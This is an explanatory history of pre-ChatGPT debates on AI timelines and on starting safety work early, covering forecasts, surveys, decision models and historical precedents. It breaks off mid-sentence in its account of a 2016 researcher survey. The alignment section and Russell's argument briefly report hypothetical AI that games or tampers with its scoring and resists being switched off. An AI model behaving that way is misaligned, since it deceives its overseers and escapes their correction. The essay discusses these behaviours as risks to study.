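# Short AI timelines before ChatGPT and the case for preparing early

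## What "short timelines" meant before ChatGPT

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of capability. From about 2000, a few researchers, philosophers and donors began to treat these estimates as a practical matter. They reasoned that if very capable AI might arrive within a working lifetime, and making it safe would take a long time, the safety work had to start well before such AI was close. Within this group, having "short timelines" meant thinking that advanced AI could well arrive in 10 to 20 years. The phrase has since come to mean about two to five years.

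The change came after November 2022, when the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, looked back at the earlier debate; she had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Proponents of short timelines, she writes, saw a real chance that extremely advanced AI would arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and concluded that the world should start preparing. She lists three preparations and closes the list with "and so on":

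- investing in AI safety research;
- building international consensus on what kinds of AI system are too dangerous to build or deploy;
- strengthening security at the companies developing the most advanced systems, so that adversaries could not steal them.

All this might take "years or decades", so the work had to begin right away.

Opponents with "long timelines" answered that nothing pointed to very advanced AI any time soon, which Toner takes to mean within the next 30 years. They wanted people to focus on the problems of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Some dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, as science fiction, while others only thought it was far off. Toner doesn't say who was right, but she thinks the debate was sensible. To show how much argument short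 timelines needed, she recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036.

### Who made the case

The oldest of the organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. Both institutes were small, with budgets of about $1 million a year each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

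More money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority. His technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then researchers at Google, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic. So lab staff were part of the group from early on, though Karnofsky noted that few people worked in both the safety organisations and mainstream AI research.

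These people differed on both forecasts and remedies. Karnofsky was willing to give a probability for the next 20 years, while Yudkowsky thought hardly anyone could predict the timing of such a development more than a year or two ahead. MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealised rational agents, while Amodei, Olah and their co-authors proposed experiments on the learning systems of the time. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, since existing systems posed few risks and rules might drive research underground or abroad.

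### Models, weights and alignment

The systems discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, developers give it a passage of text, have it predict the next word, and measure the error. A program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts well and has learned a good deal of grammar and many facts. Developers can then train it further on a narrower task or on people's ratings of its answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

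Compute is the amount of calculation used for an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Burden and colleagues reproduce a chart in which the compute used for leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and roughly every ten months after that. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of their day.

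Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check it. But training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. Burden and colleagues describe an assistant trained on approval scores. While it is weak, it scores well by helping, but a much more capable assistant could score higher by giving answers that only look good or by tampering with the scoring process. Karnofsky pointed out that tests may not catch this, because the behaviour might emerge only once a system is capable enough and has enough real-world access to carry it out.

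Karnofsky preferred the term "transformative AI" to AGI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system could lack many human abilities. For example, one that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify.

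A forecast of any of these things is a spread of probabilities over many years. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and in the same year wrote that it might quite plausibly be more than 100 years away. Both statements fit a single wide distribution. The median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, with a 50% chance that it comes later or never. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that most people hear a named year as a deadline for the prediction to come true. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

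### The three preparations

Safety research is the search for ways to train, understand and check AI systems so that they do what their developers intend. Its advocates wanted to start early because a research field needs open problems and trained people before it can produce results.

Agreement on dangerous systems means that governments and companies decide in advance which capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, would rule out building or releasing a model. This requires dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could do serious harm, and rivals who will accept the same limits.

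Protection from theft means keeping the weights of the leading models away from criminals and hostile states. A thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for the compute, and can remove the developer's safeguards.

Toner's 2025 list gives the three equal standing, unlike Karnofsky's 2016 plans. He had grant categories for technical research, strategy and policy analysis, and training new people, but none for lab security.

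### The argument and its critics

Laid out in steps, the case for preparing early has four premises:

1. There is a real chance, which need not be a high one, that advanced AI will arrive within a few decades.
2. The preparations take years or decades.
3. No reliable warning will reveal the date in time to begin then.
4. Starting early costs little beside the loss if the preparations come too late.

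The argument compares the uncertain date of AI's arrival with a preparation's lead time, the years between starting it and having it ready. If a preparation takes 15 years and AI arrives in 20, work can begin as late as five years from now. If AI arrives in 12, the preparation will be three years late even if work starts today. Someone who doesn't know which will happen has a reason to start now, even if they think a much later date is more likely than either.

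Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, denied that there was any such chance worth acting on. Karnofsky quotes him comparing work against evil AI to work against "overpopulation on the planet Mars", because the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years off. Sceptics could also point to the field's record. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites an account in which John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Karnofsky replied that researchers had been fairly circumspect since the 1970s, and that he could find no systematic argument for a wait of centuries. But his own figure rested largely on private conversations, he did not expect it to convince outsiders, and Open Philanthropy itself calls the view "very contentious".

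Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, also thought human-level AI was decades away, but he disputed just as much that it would come without warning and that preparing for it would take long. *How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization* (Etzioni, 2020) proposed watching for four "canaries", achievements that would mark a major advance in the field: AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a machine able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni argued that after one of these appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross. A point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong objected that the canaries would appear only when human-level AI was already close, and that preparing might take many years. Neither side gave a number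 of years. ChatGPT, which could hold the kind of conversation Etzioni described, appeared less than three years after his article.

The evidence for long lead times came from comparisons with other kinds of work. Karnofsky called a 20-year window "urgent" because, in the history of philanthropy, support for new fields had often taken a very long time to produce results. Ord gives more everyday examples: earning a doctorate, writing a book, and rising through the ranks of a government. He recalls that about ten years ago he did not know what his colleague Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Such cases make a lead time of a decade believable for building a profession, but they are weaker evidence of how long it takes to tighten security at a company.

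Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known statement on whether there will be a warning before AGI. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of eight groups of three failed to react or report it. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people moving because it makes it socially safe to react, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but no signal that would make it socially safe to act on them.

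Yudkowsky added that even inventors often fail to see what is coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also describes a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

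Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi as examples, and he has no count of the inventions that experts did foresee. He grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. His cases do support the claim that an expert's sense of how far off an invention is makes poor evidence, since two years away can feel the same as fifty. There is a respectable argument on the other side. Burden and colleagues report the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, and a historical study by the group AI Impacts that found sudden jumps to be rare. If AI follows this pattern, its forerunners will be visible, and the difficulty will be getting people to agree on what they mean. Some within the field thought early warning signs could be identified. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for doing so, and Cremer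 worked at Bostrom's own institute.

Etzioni also attacked the weighing of consequences, likening it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on a belief however improbable. The LessWrong reply was that people buckle seatbelts and insure houses against dangers much less likely than this one. Karnofsky had argued against acting on tiny probabilities of vast harm, but he thought 10% was too high to count as one. Etzioni's comparison therefore holds only if the chance of advanced AI within a few decades is tiny.

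He also complained that talk of distant AI distracts from problems such as discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring, an objection that does not depend on the odds. Budgets of $1 million a year were hardly crowding out other work, but the effect on public attention is harder to measure. Karnofsky also worried that alarming press coverage would lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject.

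The case for preparing early also assumes that early work will be useful later, which many doubted. Karnofsky had once thought that transformative AI would rely on methods so different from existing ones that present research would have little bearing on it. He changed his mind for two reasons. The objection was weaker if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the scenario that worried him most, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems were worth working on whenever it arrived. He also thought that even failed projects could train people who would be needed later.

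Yudkowsky was less patient with the doubt. He borrowed an image from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to TIME, Russell imagined aliens emailing humanity to say they would arrive in 30 to 50 years and receiving an out-of-office reply. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who proposes to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing what must start when. His argument puts the burden of proof on those who would delay, but work begun thirty years ahead could still be the wrong work. Karnofsky kept among his reservations the concern that early work might be futile, and Ord had set out in 2014 how one might weigh that possibility.

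## Up to 2015: whether to start work on a danger decades away

Forecasts of very capable AI are decades older than the argument about preparing for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He held that human survival depended on building it early, and he treated control as a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

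In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's forecast and added his own. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had agreed that hardware would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, though a minority thought the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He also saw little that anyone could do in the meantime. He thought a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first, and that keeping one confined was impractical. People could still influence the starting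 conditions, he wrote, but the right way to do so might not be clear.

By 2012 a small group of people did want to use the time, and they needed better evidence on how much of it there was. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and counted 170 responses. They avoided familiar terms such as AGI and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a machine would exist. These were the median answers:

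| Group | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

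The sample leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. Two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away. Only three answered, which was too few to tell.

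Opinion also depended on the wording of the question. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of those voting said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. That is a much stricter standard than doing most jobs. Müller and Bostrom warned that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever one asks, and said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to produce a well-founded forecast. Still, the four groups differed little on the early end of the range. The median respondent in each saw a one-in-ten chance of machines that could do most jobs by some year between 2020 and 2024, about a decade away.

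On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%, while the most-cited researchers put it at 21%. Some computer scientists had similar worries decades earlier. In a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

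### Which work to do first

Müller and Bostrom concluded that people should study the risks of superintelligence "before it is too late", but they did not ask how early was best. Toby Ord, their colleague at Oxford, took up that question in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Ord assumed that work on such risks would go on for decades and asked in which decade an hour of work would do the most good. He found one reason to wait and four to start.

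The reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, or that she had picked a part of the problem that didn't matter much. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have been a better focus. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

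Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let respondents choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, slightly behind two other approaches modelled on the mind or brain, and large datasets got 36%. A third of respondents chose methods that were still completely unknown. The AI systems of the following decade were neural networks trained on very large datasets, so a researcher who set out in 2013 to make some other architecture safe would probably have been working on the wrong kind of system.

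Ord's first reason to start early is course setting. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses more the longer it goes on, so working out the right direction is most valuable at the beginning. His example is a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it should have been developing people who could work on several. He counted his own essay as course setting.

Self-improvement works the same way. A degree taken at 20 is more useful than one taken at 50, because there are more years left to use it. Ord counted political influence and better-run organisations as self-improvement, provided the gain lasts and takes little to maintain. He thought it particularly valuable to make an organisation or movement less likely to collapse.

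Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting people can increase labour much faster for a while, since some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought an early hour spent this way could very well yield a hundred hours later. Such growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.

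Serial depth is the number of stages that people must finish one after another. No number of builders can put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety research has many such stages, hiring more researchers can't make up for a late start. This effect comes closest to the claim that preparation takes decades, but Ord was less sure of it than of the others. The examples he knew from business had a time scale of a couple of years at most.

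Weighing these effects, Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also thought it quite plausible that work on growth or course setting would be worth ten times as much. If he meant both figures relative to the same hour of later research, the value of an hour's work in 2014 could vary a hundredfold depending on the kind of work. He recommended course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more research on the specific risks in the decades after that.

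He did allow for some specific research early on, valuing it for what it could contribute to the later effort. It could help establish whether a risk was credible at all, win the respect of academics, and sustain a movement that might otherwise have nothing concrete to show.

Ord gave no data or calculation for the tenth or the tenfold. They are one philosopher's judgements, but his reasoning is clear enough for readers to substitute other numbers. Twelve years later, a curator on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carries a copy from the Global Priorities Project, highlighted the essay again and asked whether the movement had used the intervening decade well. One commenter thought the movement had several times drained talent and money from projects that were growing well, and still lacked the people and influence it needed to work on its problems.

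Ord's use of the survey is weaker. He inferred from its medians of 2040 and 2050 that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time to build the movement first and do research afterwards. But the same respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would arrive by 2022, only eight years off. If it had, a movement that followed his advice would have had many recruits and very little research.

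### What a ten-year delay costs

A small calculation shows how much the early dates matter. Suppose that a preparation takes 15 years and that AI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the chance of arrival within 20 years is 10%, the yearly chance is about 0.5%, and the chance that AI has still not arrived after *t* years is 0.9 raised to the power *t*/20. After 15 years this is 92.4%, so there is a 7.6% chance that AI arrives before a preparation begun today is finished. If work starts ten years from now, it finishes in year 25, and the chance rises to 12.3%. If the chance of arrival within 20 years is 50%, the formula uses 0.5 instead of 0.9.

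| Chance of AI within 20 years | Chance in each year | AI arrives first if work starts now | AI arrives first if work starts in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 40.5% | 58.0% |

Waiting ten years therefore adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of being too late on the first forecast and about 17 points on the second. The survey's probabilities fall between those of the two forecasts. A straight line between its overall median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of AI gives about a 26% chance by 2029 and 48% by 2039, when work begun in 2014 and 2024 would finish. On the second forecast, even work begun immediately has a 40% chance of finishing too late, which is a reason to look for preparations that take less than 15 years.

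The example assumes that work begun today is as likely to be the right work as work begun in ten years. If Ord is right about nearsightedness, the later work is more likely to be right. Suppose research begun now has a 50% chance of addressing the right problem and is otherwise worthless. On the 10% forecast, waiting is better if ten more years of learning would raise that chance to at least 53%. On the 50% forecast, the chance would have to rise to at least 71%. A modest chance of early AI is therefore a weak case for starting specific research at once, because even a small gain in knowledge outweighs the added risk of finishing late. If waiting makes research ten times as valuable, it is the better choice on both forecasts.

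This objection applies much less to recruiting and training people. Both will be useful whichever problem turns out to matter, so the figures in the table still roughly apply to them.

The example makes several other simplifications, some of which favor starting now and others waiting. It allows only a choice between starting now and starting in ten years, but people who start now can change course as they learn. A preparation that is two thirds finished may be worth a good deal. The constant yearly chance also means that the first ten years bring no warning, whereas in reality forecasters would revise their estimates as AI improved. Finally, the example includes only one preparation and leaves out what everyone else will be doing in the meantime.

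### Preparing for the unlikely early case

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), also at the Future of Humanity Institute, started from that last omission in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He divided the future into two cases: AI "soon", within 20 years, and AI "later", between 20 and 70 years away. He asked in which case an extra unit of safety research would be worth more. Almost everyone, he wrote, thought the later case much more likely. But researchers have a better idea of what would help if AI comes soon, and only the people already around can do that work. The later problem will receive far more work, because there will be decades more in which to do it and probably more people who care about it.

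Extra work matters less when a lot has already been done. To model this, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, which makes a single extra year worth ten times more at the lower level. The assumption suits a problem of quite unknown difficulty, which might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand.

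With this rule, the value of work for the soon case divided by the value of work for the later case is the product of three ratios:

- how likely the soon case is compared with the later one;
- how relevant research done now would be to the soon case compared with the later one;
- how many resources the later problem will receive in total compared with the soon one.

Researchers at the institute supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, the soon case was less than a quarter as likely, but an extra unit of work aimed at it was worth about three times as much.

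This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that unrealistic and built a second model in which effort grows exponentially and an early addition grows along with it. If someone raises the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. On the logarithmic rule, that adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the soon case loses the advantage it had from being short of resources. The comparison now depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, since one more unit is a larger share of a small total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon case.

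Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly favoured giving more attention to early AI. Even this weak result depends heavily on the inputs, and some estimates came from only five people. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers to all three questions gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150.

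The result also depends on the logarithmic rule, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the value of extra work fell only with the square root of total resources, the third ratio would shrink from 10 to about 3.2, and the two cases would be almost exactly equal. The part of his argument that does not depend on the figures is that an early date can deserve attention out of proportion to its likelihood, because few people will have had time to prepare for it.

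Cotton-Barratt also thought that people left to themselves would neglect the chance of AI arriving early, because nobody likes to look silly. Someone who gives early AI a 1% chance and prepares for it will, 99 times in 100, seem to have wasted their time. That makes it hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years of a career preparing for it. A large movement built on early dates could also lose credibility if AI did not arrive by then, which would make it harder to get people to take the more likely later dates seriously. He thought it possible to guard against this loss of credibility.

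### Overpopulation on Mars

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about timing, but both assumed that there was useful work to do. Andrew Ng doubted that. He made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. He said in the interview that evil AI was perhaps centuries away, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. He saw no realistic path to it from the software he and his colleagues were writing, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

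Ng's view of when human-level AI would arrive was far from the median of his peers. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought AI was 90% likely to perform most jobs at human level by 2070. Ng's evidence from translation also looks weaker now. Language models still need vastly more text than any person reads, but they translate well.

His doubt about productive work is harder to dismiss, since it is an extreme form of the nearsightedness Ord described. Some people in the safety community saw this at the time. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter wrote that Ng's statement seemed accurate even after looking into the issue. Another wrote that MIRI did not claim AI would come soon, only that nobody so uncertain of the date could be confident of having enough time. A third reported that Yann LeCun, who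 led AI research at Facebook, thought people should talk about the problem but not act on it yet.

The best-known reply came four years later from Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying about a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. Russell also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe,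 drink or eat there.

The asteroid comparison is a good answer to the claim that a distant danger can wait, but a poor one to the claim that nobody knows what to do about it. Astronomers could work out the asteroid's path and date of impact, and everyone would know to deflect or destroy it. But in 2015 people disagreed about what kind of machine the danger would come from.

Russell answered this second claim in the rest of his article. He wrote that AI researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective that people specify, but that people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. A very capable machine would then pursue the wrong thing and would resist being switched off, since it could not reach its objective if it were off. People can start researching another way to build machines without knowing when AI will arrive, and many AI researchers had already signed an open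 letter on research priorities in 2015. That does not show it was the right problem to work on, and Ord's warning applies to it as much as to any other. Ng was not persuaded, and in a later written statement to the US Senate, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, he still wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

### The search for precedents

Ng and Russell argued by analogy with events that have not happened. A few researchers instead looked for real cases of people preparing for a new kind of danger long in advance. The usual example was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw nuclear weapons. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page study by the researcher Katja Grace, who set out to check whether the familiar story about him was true and whether it held lessons for advanced AI.

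AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* draws on her study. Szilárd filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission. The patent described a critical mass and the possibility of explosives, and he wanted to keep it secret. The British War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936 after he explained that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Most other scientists took no interest for at least five years. In 1939 and 1940 he and his allies persuaded many physicists and journal editors to hold back papers on fission so that the results would not help Germany. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt to warn of a German bomb. The first nuclear weapons came in 1945, eleven years after the patent.

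Szilárd clearly foresaw the danger when most of his colleagues thought the physics too speculative to worry about. His remedies are harder to judge. The letter to Roosevelt suggested that America pursue atomic weapons itself, so one of his main efforts against the danger was to try to get a friendlier country to develop the same technology faster.

Five years after Grace's study, AI Impacts went looking for more cases. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher, Rick Korzekwa, looked into 20 leads on actions that people had taken a decade or more ahead of a problem. He spent about half an hour on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria:

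- how many years ahead people acted;
- how new the threat was;
- how little the wider scientific community supported the effort;
- how complex a prediction the solution required;
- how narrowly the solution fitted that one threat;
- how little feedback people had while working on it;
- how severe the threat was.

The score measures how closely a case resembles the situation of people working on AI risk, so a high score does not mean that the effort succeeded. It is a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the years of warning and the lack of feedback combined.

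The average was 5.6 out of 10. Szilárd, whom Korzekwa rated for comparison, scored 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. Antibiotic resistance came closest with 7.11. Preparations for the year 2000 computer bug scored 5.76, slightly above the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, the other comparison case. The campaign against leaded petrol by the geochemist Clair Patterson scored only 3.74, because the harm had already begun. The order of the list means little because the ratings are rough. For more than half the cases, Korzekwa's upper estimate was higher than his best guess for Szilárd.

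Antibiotic resistance has since turned out to be a weaker case than its score suggests. The 2020 survey credited Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, with a warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistant bacteria. But Harlan Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, found that researchers had seen resistant infections in 1942, three years before Fleming's warning. Fleming still spoke about 20 years before resistance became an urgent and widespread problem. However, he had two advantages that people working on AI risk in 2015 lacked: he could study the danger in a laboratory, and experts who advised the British government in 1947 agreed unanimously that it was real.

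Politicians listened to Fleming's early warning and passed laws because of it, but then gave way on a point where there was money to be made. Britain restricted the sale of penicillin in 1947, and by 1953 the United States had made antibiotics available only on prescription. An accidental discovery in 1949 showed that antibiotics made livestock grow faster, and American farmers quickly began adding them to feed. The United States licensed this use in 1951, and Britain followed in 1953, although members of Parliament seem to have known the risk. By the late 1960s, more than 80% of infections with one common bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, were resistant.

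A shortage of good precedents would count against early work on AI if such efforts usually fail, but much less if people have seldom tried them. AI Impacts drew this distinction itself, and 20 cases, studied for half an hour each, are too few to tell which explanation is right. The search was also likely to miss successes, because historians have little to write about when people prevent a danger early.

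The cases differed most from the usual picture of AI risk in how much feedback people got. Even people who seemed to have no feedback turned out to have some. The Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against an invasion that never came, could watch other countries' battles to see which weapons and tactics worked. AI Impacts offered two interpretations. Feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI will get it too, or AI may be a rare exception in which people get no chance to learn from their first serious mistake. Ord advised leaving specific research until later, when researchers would know more. That advice is more attractive under the first interpretation, because later researchers could learn from real systems. Under the second, they would gain less of that knowledge by waiting.

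The criteria also leave out much of what Ord recommended for the early years. A case scored higher if its solution was useful only against one threat, but trained researchers, money and political influence are useful against many threats, and there are plenty of precedents for building them up in advance.

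## 2016 to 2019: a one-in-ten chance within twenty years

Ord and Cotton-Barratt had considered in theory how to divide effort between early and late arrival dates. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky faced the same question when deciding how to spend a large donor's money. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%.

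He started with surveys, and thought the most useful was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited AI researchers. Their median date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and the mean was 2034, still within his 20 years. But he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought and had not allowed for the money and people then pouring into the field. He found hardware trends even less helpful. Affordable computers might already match the processing power of a brain, or might do so within 20 years, but that is a poor guide to when anyone will know how to use that power.

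He gave more weight to recent progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. One system learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, without separate tuning for each game. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five.

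Deep learning, a general method, had contributed to all these results, and Karnofsky's forecast depended on how many intellectual skills such methods could cover. Transformative AI might need only one to three more breakthroughs as broad as deep learning if a few general methods cover most skills, but it would need a very large number of separate discoveries if every skill requires its own specialised algorithm. He thought that existing knowledge of brains and of AI was compatible with either possibility.

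Karnofsky's advisers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, later joined by three other early-career researchers, listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. It was not clear that the list was long, many of the problems might share solutions, and none obviously needed decades of trial and error. Together, the views of the people working on the list suggested a chance of at least 10% within 20 years. Karnofsky did not publish the list with his forecast, so outsiders could not check it.

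He denied that 10% was just a number people give when they have no idea. He gave 5% or less to some other developments that might sound about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and he named findings that would have lowered his figure, including a longer and more varied list of open problems. This is a fair answer to the charge of guesswork, but his three main advisers were close friends, and researchers who have chosen to work on a promising method are likely to think well of its prospects.

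Karnofsky thought a 10% chance was enough to act on because he compared causes by expected value, which multiplies what is at stake by its probability. The biggest changes in US policy that his organisation had discussed might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, which might go very well or end in a global catastrophe, seemed to him important enough to outrank those changes even with only a 10% chance of happening. Few other donors were funding such work, so new money could achieve more. The first commitment consisted more of senior staff time than of grants, and he planned to review it after about a year.

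The 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and the chance of a disaster is lower. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, partly because he expected people to take precautions. His case therefore depends heavily on how high the stakes are.

### What researchers expected

Three days before Karnofsky's post, a team led by Katja Grace began collecting answers to a much larger survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting enthusiasts in particular. Respondents differed little from non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country, although their opinions may still have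 differed.

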